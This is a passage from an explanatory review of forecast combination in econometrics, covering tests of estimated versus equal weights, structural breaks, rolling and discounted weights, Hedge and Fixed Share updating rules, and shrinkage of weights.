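Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test also loses power as the differences become more correlated over time. Beyond a certain point it has no power and often rejects when the methods are equally accurate. They compared a simple autoregression for euro area inflation with two naive forecasts, a constant 2% and a rolling average. The naive forecasts were less accurate at short horizons, but their errors were so persistent that the test did not reject equal accuracy. It can therefore be harder to show that a forecast beats a poor competitor than a good one.

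The size of the test can also be wrong in short samples, because *σ̂* is an estimate. One correction that Coroneo and Iacone describe takes the threshold from Student's *t*-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With eight degrees of freedom, for instance, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.31. This makes false rejections less common when the persistence is mild.

### A simulation with known best weights

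Frazier and colleagues measured the power of the test in a simulation that extends the one by Smith and Wallis. The series is again a second-order autoregression, meaning that it depends on its last two values, and each model again uses only one of them. The researchers chose the coefficients of the autoregression so that the best weight on the first model was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

They used half of each sample to estimate the models and then the weights, and the other half to compare this combination with one that had fixed weights. Their test was one-sided, so it rejected the null hypothesis only if the estimated weights were significantly more accurate. They repeated the whole procedure 5,000 times for each setting, with samples of 30 to 2,000 observations.

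When the best weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. The result was the same for combinations of whole probability distributions, judged by the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the outcome. A thousand quarters is 250 years. Quarterly data from 1960 to 2026 provide 268 observations, which leaves 134 for evaluation after an even split. Monthly data over the same period provide only about 800.

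When the fixed weights were the best ones, the test almost never rejected them, instead of rejecting them the intended 5% of the time. Frazier and colleagues treat this as a fault because their null hypothesis compares the two sets of weights as they would be without estimation error. It is less of a problem for someone choosing a forecasting method. If equal weights are optimal, estimated weights can only be less accurate on average, so a one-sided test should seldom favour them.

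### Why the weights barely register

Forecasters usually combine models by first estimating each model's coefficients separately, then holding the models fixed while estimating the weights. The estimated weights are therefore close to the bottom of the U-shaped MSFE curve, where a small change in the weights hardly alters the MSFE.

Suppose equal weights are optimal and the researcher obtains four times as much data. The typical distance between the estimated and the optimal weight halves, so the resulting loss, which depends on the square of that distance, falls to a quarter. The test statistic multiplies the average difference by √*P*, which only doubles, so the contribution of the weights to the statistic halves, and it approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

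Errors in the models' coefficients don't fade in this way. Each model's coefficients minimise its own MSFE, usually not the combination's, so a small error in them can noticeably raise or lower the combination's MSFE. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that in large samples the variation in a combination's accuracy comes from estimating the models, and that estimating the weights adds nothing. They present this as contradicting Claeskens and colleagues' finding that random weights add variance, but the conflict is mostly about sample size. The loss from estimating weights shrinks faster than the other sources of variation as the sample grows, but it still matters in short samples.

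Frazier and colleagues derive how far apart the weights must be for the test to detect the difference. This minimum distance shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times as much in most testing problems. If the actual distance between the weights shrinks faster than the fourth root as the sample grows, the probability of rejection goes to zero. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the test can reject too often or too rarely.

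This derivation requires *σ̂* to stay well above zero as the difference in accuracy shrinks. Econometricians have long known of a similar problem with nested models, where one model is a special case of the other, as equal weights are of estimated weights. For example, adding a useless predictor to an autoregression leaves its errors unchanged once the coefficients are known, and the normal approximation then fails, as *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) explains. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) adds that *σ̂* may go to zero along with the average difference, depending on how it is calculated. The ratio then need not go to zero, but the thresholds from the normal distribution are still wrong.

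Frazier and colleagues multiply the average difference by *P* instead of √*P* to obtain a stable distribution. The result behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables minus a second random term. Its distribution depends on the models, the combination method and the measure of accuracy, so no general table of thresholds is possible. A researcher can instead simulate a threshold for each application by ignoring the second term, which makes the test somewhat cautious. The table compares this corrected test with the usual one when both use the MSFE and a nominal size of 5%.

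| Best weight on the first model | Observations | Usual test rejects equal weights | Corrected test rejects equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| About 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| About 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| About 0.42 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 15% |
| About 0.42 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 30% |
| About 0.42 | 5,000 | 1.0% | 65% |

The corrected test is far more powerful, but the difference it detects is tiny. The coefficients that Frazier and colleagues used for the last three rows imply that equal weights have an MSFE only 0.2% above the optimum, so a forecaster would lose little by missing the difference. Even the corrected test misses it 85% of the time with 1,000 observations, so better thresholds would not let a comparison based on 60 quarters detect it reliably.

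### Estimating the models and weights together

As a remedy, Frazier and colleagues prefer to estimate all the coefficients and weights in one step, choosing the values that make the combined forecast most accurate. In their simulations, the usual test rejected two-step combinations in favour of the one-step combination at a rate that rose quickly towards 100% as the sample grew. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the one-step combination beats both kinds of two-step combination once the sample is large enough.

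In the simulated process in the last rows of the table, nearly all of the gain comes from changing the models' coefficients rather than their weights. Each value is 0.4 times the previous value, minus 0.45 times the value before that, plus a shock with a variance of 1. When the models are estimated separately, the first has a coefficient of about 0.28 and the second about −0.34. An equally weighted average of their forecasts has an MSFE of 1.145, and the optimal weights lower it only to 1.143. Setting the coefficients to 0.8 and −0.9 and keeping equal weights gives the combined forecast the same coefficients as the process, 0.4 and −0.45, and lowers the MSFE to 1.00.

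Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the same forecast if the coefficients are 1.6 and −0.6. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that one-step estimation can have several equally good solutions of this kind. In this example, the whole gain of nearly 13% comes from re-estimating the coefficients, which turns two small models into one larger, correct model. The gain is a good argument for joint estimation, but it is not evidence that unequal weights are better than equal ones.

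Their test on real data uses daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of US shares. They combined two models of how the volatility of returns changes from day to day, one with normally distributed shocks and one that allows more extreme shocks. They estimated everything on 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and evaluated forecasts of the distribution of the next day's return on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019.

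| Combination | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Two steps, equal weights | 3.3481 |
| Two steps, estimated weights | 3.3459 |
| One step | 3.3596 |

The paper describes these as scores for the estimation years, but that must be a mistake, because the estimated weights maximise the score in those years and could not have done worse than equal weights. In the evaluation years, the test gave no evidence that estimated weights did better than equal weights (*p* = 0.83), but strong evidence that the one-step combination did (*p* = 0.00006).

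The one-step combination gave the actual outcome a probability density only about 1.2% higher on a typical day. A test can detect a gain of that size over thousands of days, but the same average gain over 60 forecasts would produce a test statistic of only about 0.5. Zischke and colleagues also found an advantage for one-step estimation on S&P 500 returns from 1988 to 2021, but this is the same series over mostly the same years, so it adds little independent support. Neither study tests output, unemployment, prices or interest rates.

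Macroeconomic forecasters often couldn't use joint estimation, because it requires access to the models, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters and some other sources supply only forecasts. The testing problem remains in those cases, because the MSFE curve is just as flat when the forecasts come from people. In large pools, estimating the many models' coefficients together on a few hundred quarters of data could easily lose more accuracy than it gains. The proof that one-step estimation does better applies to large samples and doesn't establish how well it would do in small ones.

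Few researchers have followed up the argument. IDEAS, an index of economics papers, lists only two works that cite Frazier and colleagues, one of them by two members of the same team. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) proposes updating a comparison of two methods after each new outcome and stopping once the evidence crosses a preset limit. The error probabilities hold in finite samples, so the procedure suits short records better than the usual thresholds do. It was more powerful than the usual tests in simulated cases where those tests are known to do badly, but Frazier and Poskitt did not try it on macroeconomic forecasts.

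A related experiment gives less encouraging results for forecasting in one step, without first fitting the models and then weighting them. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained a neural network to forecast simulated series that were weighted mixtures of two standard types of time-series model. On six collections of real yearly and quarterly series, it was more accurate than an equal-weights average of two similar networks, each trained on one type of model, for 48% to 59% of the series. The share was between 48% and 53% in four of the collections. These shares do not measure the size of the gains, and the averaged networks were already good forecasters, but one-step estimation evidently does not always produce a clear improvement.

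### What "no significant difference" means

When a test fails to reject equal weights, the data are compatible with no difference in accuracy, but they may be equally compatible with a useful difference. In the example of models A and B with 60 quarters of evaluation data, suppose estimated and equal weights have exactly the same MSFE. The 95% confidence interval would still run from estimated weights being about 10% better to their being about 10% worse. Reporting this interval is more informative than reporting only that the test did not reject.

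The result also depends on which question the researcher asks. Frazier and colleagues ask whether the best possible weights would beat equal weights, while a forecaster needs to know whether estimated weights will beat them. As Coroneo and Iacone note, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White showed that the Diebold-Mariano test can address the forecaster's question if the estimation error does not disappear as the sample grows, as when the forecaster uses a rolling window of fixed length. Because the test averages over the whole evaluation sample, it can still miss periods in which one method was better, and detecting those requires other tests.

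Low power explains why studies so often fail to find a significant advantage for estimated weights, but not why equal weights so often have the lower MSFE. If estimated weights were more accurate and the tests were too weak to confirm it, estimated weights should still have the lower MSFE more often than not. Clemen and Winkler's estimated optimal weights lost to equal weights in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. Such losses require an explanation based on the forecasts themselves, such as estimation error or a change in which models do best.

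## Do weights that worked in the past keep working?

Estimated weights can fail on later data because the record was too short to estimate the best weights accurately, or because the best weights have since changed. A longer record reduces estimation error, but after a change its oldest data are misleading. The relative accuracy of macroeconomic models does change by more than chance would produce. These changes are hard to track because weights that adjust quickly to new data also respond to noise.

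### Predictors that helped in one period but not the next

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested whether asset prices such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates help to forecast inflation and output growth. They used data for 1959 to 1999 from the seven countries in their later combination study, and added measures of activity, wages, prices and money for comparison. Each model forecast inflation or output growth from that variable's past values and one predictor. They compared each model's forecasts with those from a plain autoregression, separately for 1971 to 1984 and 1985 to 1999.

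The best-known predictor of output was the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For US GDP growth over four quarters, the model with the term spread had an MSFE 0.48 times that of the autoregression in the first period and 2.51 times in the second. A forecaster who combined the two models at the end of 1984 with inverse-MSFE weights would have put 68% on the term-spread model, which then forecast much less accurately than the autoregression.

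Such reversals were common. At the four-quarter horizon, 6% of 211 inflation models based on asset prices beat the autoregression in both periods, 18% only in the first, 29% only in the second and 46% in neither. For output, the corresponding shares were 10%, 21%, 16% and 53%. The next table covers all types of predictor and is calculated from the shares Stock and Watson report, so each entry could be off by a few points.

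| Series and horizon | Beat the autoregression in 1985–99, having beaten it in 1971–84 | Beat it in 1985–99, having lost to it in 1971–84 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2 quarters | 29% | 30% |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 31% | 25% |
| Inflation, 8 quarters | 35% | 27% |
| Output, 2 quarters | 43% | 38% |
| Output, 4 quarters | 39% | 34% |
| Output, 8 quarters | 39% | 29% |

Stock and Watson concluded that success in the second period was essentially unrelated to success in the first. Their table shows a slightly stronger link, especially at eight quarters, but a model that succeeded in the first period still had less than an even chance of succeeding in the second. The size of a model's advantage did not carry over either. At four quarters, the correlation between the logarithms of a model's relative MSFEs in the two periods was −0.08 across all predictors, and about −0.2 for asset prices.

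Short samples alone could produce some of this instability. To find out how much, Stock and Watson fitted a small vector autoregression to each of 788 pairs of predictor and outcome over the full forty years, generated artificial data from these models with the coefficients held constant, and repeated the forecasting exercise. The middle half of the changes in relative MSFE between the two periods spanned 0.12 in the artificial data and 0.34 in the real data. Short samples therefore explain only part of the instability, and the rest must come from changes in the relationships between predictors and outcomes.

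Over the full sample, 40% of the predictors passed a standard significance test for explaining inflation, but only 9% beat the autoregression in both periods at the two-quarter horizon. Models that passed the test were no more likely to do well in both periods than models that failed it, which is another reason to distrust AIC weights and other weights based on fit to past data.

Averages of these forecasts were reliable, though the individual forecasts were not. Stock and Watson dropped the highest and lowest forecast at each date and averaged the rest. For consumer prices, this trimmed mean of all the models had a lower MSFE than the autoregression in 41 of 42 combinations of country, horizon and period, and tied in the other. It was usually more accurate than the autoregression for output too, but the gains could shrink. For US industrial production over eight quarters, the relative MSFE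 rose from 0.70 in the first period to 0.93 in the second.

Averaging worked less well when every model shared a second predictor, such as the term spread in the output models. Stock and Watson argue that the shared predictor made the models go wrong together, so their failures no longer averaged out. They did not compare the trimmed mean with estimated weights in this study, so although it shows why weights based on past accuracy are risky, it does not show how much accuracy such weights would have lost.

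### Evidence that rankings persist

Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006), in *Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies*, ranked linear and non-linear time-series models for many economic variables in the same seven countries. Their results were more hopeful, because models near the top or bottom of the ranking tended to stay there.

The two findings can both be true. A ranking may persist for a few years and still break down over fifteen, and a model can remain better than most of its competitors while forecasting less accurately than an autoregression. It is useful to know that the worst models tend to stay bad, because a forecaster can drop them without knowing which of the others is best. Aiolfi and Timmermann designed their combination method around this pattern. It groups models with similar past accuracy, averages the forecasts within each group, estimates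 weights for those averages, and then shrinks the weights towards equality. The method therefore uses the broad ranking but not the small differences between neighbouring models, which are the least likely to last.

### Breaks that hit models differently

David Hendry and Michael Clements argue in *Pooling of Forecasts* that structural breaks explain much of the success of averaging. They focus on shifts in a variable's average level, which damage forecasts most. If a shift makes one model's forecast too high and another's too low, the average of the two may be nearly right.

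They illustrate this with an outcome that is the sum of two predictors, X and Z, plus a small random shock. One model uses only X and the other only Z. Because the predictors have a correlation of 0.75, each model's coefficient includes part of the missing predictor's effect and so overstates the effect of its own. The coefficient on Z, for instance, is 2.13 instead of 1.

If the average level of Z rises by one unit just before the forecast, the outcome also rises by one unit. The model with X predicts no rise and is too low by 1.0, while the model with Z predicts a rise of 2.13 and is too high by 1.13. The plain average of the two forecasts is too high by only 0.06. Hendry and Clements simulated this 50,000 times with 20 past observations and obtained the following MSFEs.

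| Shift in Z | Correlation of X and Z | Model with X | Model with Z | Plain average | Estimated optimal weights | Inverse-MSFE weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| One unit | 0.75 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Two units | 0.75 | 4.64 | 6.50 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Two units | −0.75 | 4.65 | 6.52 | 5.38 | 4.13 | 5.02 |

Without a shift, both kinds of estimated weights gave slightly more accurate forecasts than the plain average. The larger weight went to the model with X, which had the better record. After the shift, that larger weight made the combined forecast too low, and the plain average was the most accurate method. Estimation error cannot explain the reversal, because the same weights, estimated from the same number of observations, had done better than the average when Z did not move.

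Hendry and Clements describe a more general version of the problem. A model may have a good record only because no break has affected it yet. It will then get a large estimated weight, and the combination will lose more accuracy than a plain average when a break comes. Estimating the weights also tends to exclude simple models that adapt quickly to breaks, because those models add little in quiet periods. For example, a forecast that the latest change will repeat may be useless for ten years and then become the best in the pool.

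The argument fails in the last row of the table, where the predictors are negatively correlated. Both models forecast too low after the shift, so their errors cannot cancel. The plain average does worse than the model with X, and the estimated optimal weights do better than both because they put a negative weight on the model with Z. Estimated weights also beat the average when X and Z shift in opposite directions, with an MSFE of 0.68 against 1.37. Which method is more accurate depends on how the break affects each model, which nobody knows beforehand.

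Averaging forecasts cannot correct for a break in the outcome itself. When Hendry and Clements raised the level of the outcome without changing X or Z, the forecasts from both models and all the combinations were too low by 0.61 on average. Combining still reduced the MSFE, because it reduced the rest of the error. But a model that adapts to the new level may help more. For the British utility output that Bates and Granger forecast, an exponential trend fitted to changes instead of levels had a sum of squared errors of 59.0, lower than that of any weighted average of the original trends.

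Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann tested how much structural breaks can explain the success of simple combinations. They estimated factor models on US data, then used them to simulate economies with and without breaks. The simulations without breaks could not reproduce how well simple combinations do in practice. Adding breaks brought the simulations only modestly closer, so breaks are at best a partial explanation.

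### Testing for a change in relative accuracy

A change in the economy does not always change which model forecasts best. Rossi (2021) shows in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. In Hendry and Clements' simulation, for example, the effects of two variables on the outcome stayed constant, yet the forecast errors grew several times larger when one of them shifted. Rossi therefore recommends testing the forecasts directly.

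The Diebold-Mariano test averages over the whole evaluation sample, so if one method's MSFE is 0.2 lower than another's for ten years and 0.2 higher for the next ten, the differences cancel out and the test detects none. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed two tests for such cases.

Their fluctuation test calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic over a window that moves through the evaluation sample. For a window of *m* forecasts, the statistic is

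*F*ₜ = √*m* × (average difference in squared errors within the window) / *σ̂*,

where *σ̂* comes from the whole sample. The null hypothesis is that the methods are equally accurate at every date, and the test rejects it if *F*ₜ ever crosses a threshold. Because the researcher looks at many windows, one of them is likely to look unusual by chance, so the threshold must be higher than 1.96. It is about 2.8 if the window covers half of the sample, and higher for shorter windows. A plot of *F*ₜ also shows roughly when each method was ahead.

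The one-time reversal test checks for a single lasting change in the relative accuracy of two forecasting methods. It combines a test of the average difference in accuracy with a search over possible dates for the change. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher can then check whether one method was better throughout or the two swapped places and, if they swapped, estimate when.

Both tests have little power when the record is short. In the earlier example of models A and B, the difference in squared errors between equal and optimal weights has a standard deviation of 0.37. With 60 quarters and a window of 30, the fluctuation statistic reaches 2.8 only if the average difference within some window is about 0.19, or roughly a fifth of the MSFE, while the true difference is 0.04. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*,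 add that when the researcher allows for correlation between successive errors, Giacomini and Rossi's tests can lose power as the change grows. They recommend standard tests for a break in the average difference instead.

Confirming a past reversal is not enough for a forecaster to decide what to do next. Rossi notes that changes are much easier to detect in hindsight than at the end of the sample, where a forecaster needs to know about them. In *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, Zhu and Timmermann study when it helps to switch between forecasts based on variables that track their accuracy. Switching helps if those variables identify the better forecast reliably enough for the gain to exceed the accuracy lost by estimating how they relate to forecast performance.

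### Rolling windows and discounting

Forecasters can rarely tell when a break happened soon enough to adjust for it, so they usually update the weights continually, using a rolling window or discounting. Both methods adapt to change by giving old errors less influence, but this also makes the weights noisier.

To see how large the two effects are, suppose that models A and B, whose errors again have a correlation of 0.5, swap levels of accuracy after 60 quarters. B is then the more accurate model, and the optimal weight on A falls from 0.68 to 0.32. The table shows by roughly what percentage each method's MSFE exceeds the optimum at the time. Each figure combines the loss from noise, which is one divided by the effective number of observations, with the loss from using data from before the swap.

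| Method | Just before the swap | Just after | Five years later | Fifteen years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1.7% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expanding window | 1.7% | 20% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Rolling window, 60 quarters | 1.7% | 20% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| Rolling window, 20 quarters | 5.0% | 23% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Discount factor of 0.95 a quarter | 2.8% | 21% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Equal weights | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

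The 20-quarter window adapts within five years, but its weights are so noisy that it never does better than equal weights. The 60-quarter window is more accurate in stable periods but takes fifteen years to adjust fully after the models swap ranks. Discounting does best among the updated weights, but it still takes about five and a half years after the swap to overtake equal weights. If the models swapped ranks every five years, equal weights would be the better choice, even though they are not optimal at any date.

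These figures assume that outcomes are known immediately. For forecasts made a year ahead, the first error from the new period is not known until a year later, so every method except equal weights continues to perform at its worst for that extra year.

Similar trade-offs arise when forecasters estimate the models themselves. According to Rossi, Hashem Pesaran and Timmermann found that it can be best to keep some data from before a break, even when the date of the break is known, because the extra observations reduce noise by more than they add bias. They also suggested averaging forecasts made with many different window lengths, which has worked well in practice. Stock and Watson's results were less encouraging for adaptive methods in small models of the US economy. Short windows and drifting coefficients reduced bias but often added enough variance to raise the MSFE.

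### Hedge and Fixed Share

Computer scientists have studied the same problem without assuming anything about how the data arise. Their best-known rule is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997. After each outcome, the forecaster multiplies every model's weight by a factor that shrinks with its latest loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With squared errors, the rule is

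new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ exp(−*η* *e*ᵢ²) / [*w*₁ exp(−*η* *e*₁²) + … + *w*ₙ exp(−*η* *e*ₙ²)],

where *e*ᵢ is model *i*'s latest error and *η* is the learning rate. A higher rate makes the weights react more strongly. The rule resembles AFTER, the procedure that Qian and colleagues tested, and like AFTER it ignores correlations between the models' errors.

Hedge never forgets. Each weight depends on the model's total loss since the start, so a model with a poor early record can take a very long time to recover. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth addressed this in 1998 with Fixed Share. In a common version, the forecaster first applies Hedge, then takes a fixed fraction *α* of every weight and divides it equally among all *N* models:

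final *w*ᵢ = (1 − *α*) × Hedge weight + *α*/*N*.

No weight can then fall below *α*/*N*. Researchers have applied Fixed Share to UK inflation and Hedge to US growth.

The table shows an example with the three unemployment forecasts from the first section and an outcome of 4.5%. The weights start equal, the learning rate is 2, and the shared fraction is 10%.

| Forecast | Squared error | Old weight | Multiplier | Weight after Hedge | Weight after Fixed Share |
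|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.607 | 0.269 | 0.275 |
| 4.3% | 0.04 | 0.333 | 0.923 | 0.409 | 0.402 |
| 4.9% | 0.16 | 0.333 | 0.726 | 0.322 | 0.323 |

The two rules give nearly the same weights after one update, but the weights differ greatly over time. Suppose one of two models has a squared error 0.2 larger than the other's every quarter for five years. Hedge reduces the worse model's weight to about 0.03%, while Fixed Share keeps it at about 14%. If the models then swap places, Hedge takes another five years to return to equal weights, while Fixed Share gives the newly better model more than half the weight after four quarters. But if they never swap, Fixed Share leaves about 14% on the worse model indefinitely.

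### What a regret guarantee promises

Regret is the difference between the combined forecast's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. Hedge limits regret for any sequence of outcomes, including one with breaks.

The proof for squared errors is short. Suppose no model's error ever exceeds *M*, and set the learning rate no higher than 1/(2*M*²). Within that range, exp(−*η* × squared error) is a concave function of the forecast, so its value for the combined forecast is at least the weighted average of its values for the models. Multiplying these inequalities over all periods, with the weights that Hedge produces, gives

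exp(−*η* × combined total loss) ≥ average over models of exp(−*η* × model's total loss).

The right side is at least 1/*N* times the best model's term. Taking logarithms gives

combined total loss ≤ best model's total loss + ln(*N*)/*η*.

In the unemployment example, no error exceeds 0.5 points, which permits a learning rate of 2. If errors stayed within that limit, the combined forecast's total squared error could exceed the best model's by at most ln(3)/2, or about 0.55, no matter how many forecasts were made. Over 20 forecasts, that is an average of less than 0.03 per forecast.

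The guarantee becomes much weaker when large errors are possible. If models can miss by 3 points, the learning rate must fall to 1/18 and the limit rises to 19.8. Over 60 forecasts, this allows an average squared error up to 0.33 above the best model's. At that learning rate, the update in the table would have produced weights of 0.331, 0.335 and 0.333, so to protect against rare large errors, the weights must hardly change in normal times.

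The guarantee is relative to the best single model. Equal weights often beat every model in the pool, so a method can satisfy the guarantee and still do worse than a plain average. A forecaster can address this by adding the equal-weighted average to the pool and giving it half of the initial weight. The method's total loss can then exceed that of equal weights by at most ln(2)/*η*, or 0.35 at a learning rate of 2, but it isn't guaranteed to be lower.

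Fixed Share guarantees a limit on how much worse the combined forecast can do than a stronger competitor, someone who switches between models at the best possible moments. The limit rises with each switch. For three models, 60 forecasts and a learning rate of 2, allowing one switch raises it from 0.55 to about 3.6, even with the shared fraction chosen well. Both guarantees are weaker when outcomes arrive late. For quarterly forecasts a year ahead, one simple solution is to keep four sets of weights and update each once a year, but this multiplies the limit by four.

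### Outcomes that arrive late and change

Because agencies revise GDP, forecasters who update their weights also have to decide which version of the outcome to learn from. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, studied this choice using electricity demand. They took the day-ahead forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones and made two corrected versions, one with a fixed adjustment learned from earlier data and one with an adjustment continually updated from recent errors. The Hedge algorithm then set the weights on the three forecasts, using only errors known at the time.

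When Kim and colleagues tested the combination on the same version of the outcome it had learned from, it reduced the average squared error in all seven zones. Using a single correction was much riskier. The fixed correction alone made the forecasts worse in three zones. Where the published forecast was already accurate, the continually updated correction alone raised the average squared error by as much as 85%, and another correction, fitted to held-out data and tested for comparison, raised it by as much as 102%. Hedge avoided such losses by leaving most of the weight on the published forecast.

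Kim and colleagues found that the method improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones when it learned from provisional figures but was judged on settled ones. Learning from the settled figures restored the improvement in all seven, even when those figures arrived thirty days late.

The failure came from bias in the provisional data, not from the weights. Both corrections were fitted to that data and shared its bias, which weights that sum to one cannot remove. Macroeconomic models fitted to preliminary GDP figures could have the same problem. It might be smaller for survey forecasts if some forecasters try to predict the final figure.

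But the results may not carry over to GDP. Electricity demand provides far more observations than quarterly data, and a thirty-day wait is short compared with the years over which agencies revise GDP. Kim and colleagues also found that the forecasts in the pool must not change much while the forecaster waits for outcomes, and that the record must be long enough to set good starting weights. Both conditions are harder to meet with a few dozen quarterly forecasts made a year ahead. They also stress that they observed the small losses in experiments, and that the regret guarantee does not imply them.

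### Fixed and updated weights across 2008 and 2020

The most direct test of updating would compare weights set once with weights recalculated each quarter, using the same forecasts, but the older studies did not do this. Clemen and Winkler compared updated weights with equal ones, as did Stock and Watson in their seven-country study, where slowly changing weights did better than quickly changing ones. Both evaluation periods ended before 2000. The studies show that fast updating can make forecasts less accurate, but not whether any updating is better than none, or what happens in a crisis as severe as those of 2008 and 2020.

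Evidence suggests that the relative accuracy of forecasts changed around 2008. Rossi cites Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright, who found that the predictors that would have helped during the financial crisis were different from those that help in normal times. Rossi also applied the fluctuation test to probability forecasts of US growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and from a vector autoregression. The two were about equally accurate in the early 2000s, so a forecaster who estimated weights on that period would have had no reason to prefer the survey. Near the crisis, however, the survey became the more accurate of the two.

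Switching to more flexible models would not have been a safe response either. Ferrara, Marcellino and Mogliani, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting During the Great Recession*, compared linear and non-linear models for many countries. The non-linear models were more accurate in almost 40% of cases but did not outperform the linear ones on average, even during the recession.

Part of the failure in 2008 was common to all forecasters. Both the Federal Reserve and the American SPF, forecasting three quarters ahead, badly underestimated the fall in output. When every forecast is far too high, neither fixed nor updated weights can help much, as in Hendry and Clements' case of a break in the outcome itself. Updating the weights could help only afterwards, by favouring the forecasters who adapted fastest to the recovery.

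The pandemic created a different problem, because a single quarter could dominate the record. US unemployment averaged about 13% in the second quarter of 2020, after being below 4% at the start of the year. Suppose that one model had forecast 3.6% for that quarter and another 4.0%, and that their MSFEs over all other quarters were 0.25 and 0.50. Neither model could have foreseen the shock, and their squared errors for that quarter were 88 and 81. Inverse-MSFE weights would have put 0.67 on the first model before the pandemic and 0.52 afterwards, with a 60-quarter window. With a 20-quarter window, its weight would have fallen to 0.49, then jumped back to 0.67 five years later, when the pandemic quarter dropped out of the window. Hedge with a learning rate of 2 would have changed the weights even more, reducing the ratio of the first model's weight to the second's to less than one millionth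 of its previous value.

Fixed weights would have done better than updated ones here, because the models' usual accuracy had not changed. After a lasting change, updated weights would do better. In the summer of 2020 a forecaster could not easily have known which case applied, and the updating rules respond to both in the same way. Capping the influence of any one error, or using ranks, limits the damage from an isolated shock but also slows the response when a shock begins a lasting change.

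## Do shrinking the weights or dropping models help?

Forecasters can use weights partway between equal and estimated ones, or average a few models and ignore the rest. In recent tests, these methods nearly always beat unrestricted estimated weights. They often beat the plain average too, usually by less than 15% in MSFE. The largest reported gains depend on settings the researchers chose after seeing the outcomes.

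### Keeping part of an estimated weight

Shrinkage pulls each estimated weight part of the way towards a target. If the target is equal weights,

new weight = 1/*N* + *δ* × (estimated weight − 1/*N*),

where *δ* is the share of the departure from equal weights that the forecaster keeps. Setting *δ* to zero gives equal weights, and setting it to one gives the estimated weights. Suppose a regression puts 0.90 on one model and 0.10 on another. With *δ* = 0.5, the weights become 0.70 and 0.30, which still sum to one. The same formula follows from Bayesian statistics, as Diebold and Shin explain in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination* (2018). A forecaster who starts with a prior belief centred on equal weights will use a smaller *δ* the firmer that belief is.

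Models A and B from the earlier sections show how much shrinkage can gain. The optimal weight on A is 0.68, which is 0.18 away from a half, and with 20 past outcomes the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.19. Shrinking the estimate multiplies its variance by *δ*² but biases it towards a half by (1 − *δ*) × 0.18. The expected MSFE is lowest when

*δ* = *d*² / (*d*² + *v*),

where *d* is the distance of the optimal weight from a half and *v* is the variance of the estimated weight. Here that gives *δ* = 0.47. The MSFE is then 2.4% above the optimum, against 4.5% for equal weights and 5.0% for the unshrunk estimate.

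A real forecaster does not know *d*, and so does not know the best *δ*. In this example *δ* does not have to be exact, since any value between zero and 0.94 beats both equal weights and the full estimate. If the two models were equally accurate, any shrunk estimate would do worse than equal weights, but *δ* = 0.5 would incur only a quarter of the loss from using the full estimate.

With many models, researchers usually shrink the weights by adding a penalty to the regression. They choose the weights that minimise

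sum of squared errors + *λ* × [(*w*₁ − 1/*N*)² + … + (*w*ₙ − 1/*N*)²].

A higher *λ* keeps the weights closer to equal. Ridge regression uses squared terms like these, while LASSO uses absolute values, which can set some weights exactly at the target. The standard versions of both methods shrink the weights toward zero instead of 1/*N*. The forecaster still has to choose *λ*, ideally without looking at the evaluation sample.

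### Averaging a small model with a larger one

Shrinkage also explains why averaging two models can help when one contains the other. Suppose a small model predicts inflation from its own past, and a larger one adds the output gap, the difference between actual output and an estimate of what the economy can sustain. If the coefficients were known, there would be no reason to combine the two, because the larger model would be better if the output gap had any predictive value and identical to the smaller one if it had none. But the coefficients are estimates, and the error in the output gap's coefficient can reduce accuracy by more than the variable improves it.

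Clark and McCracken (2006), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, derived the best weights for this case. With one extra variable, the weight on the small model is

1 / (1 + *Tb*²*s*ₓ²/*s*²),

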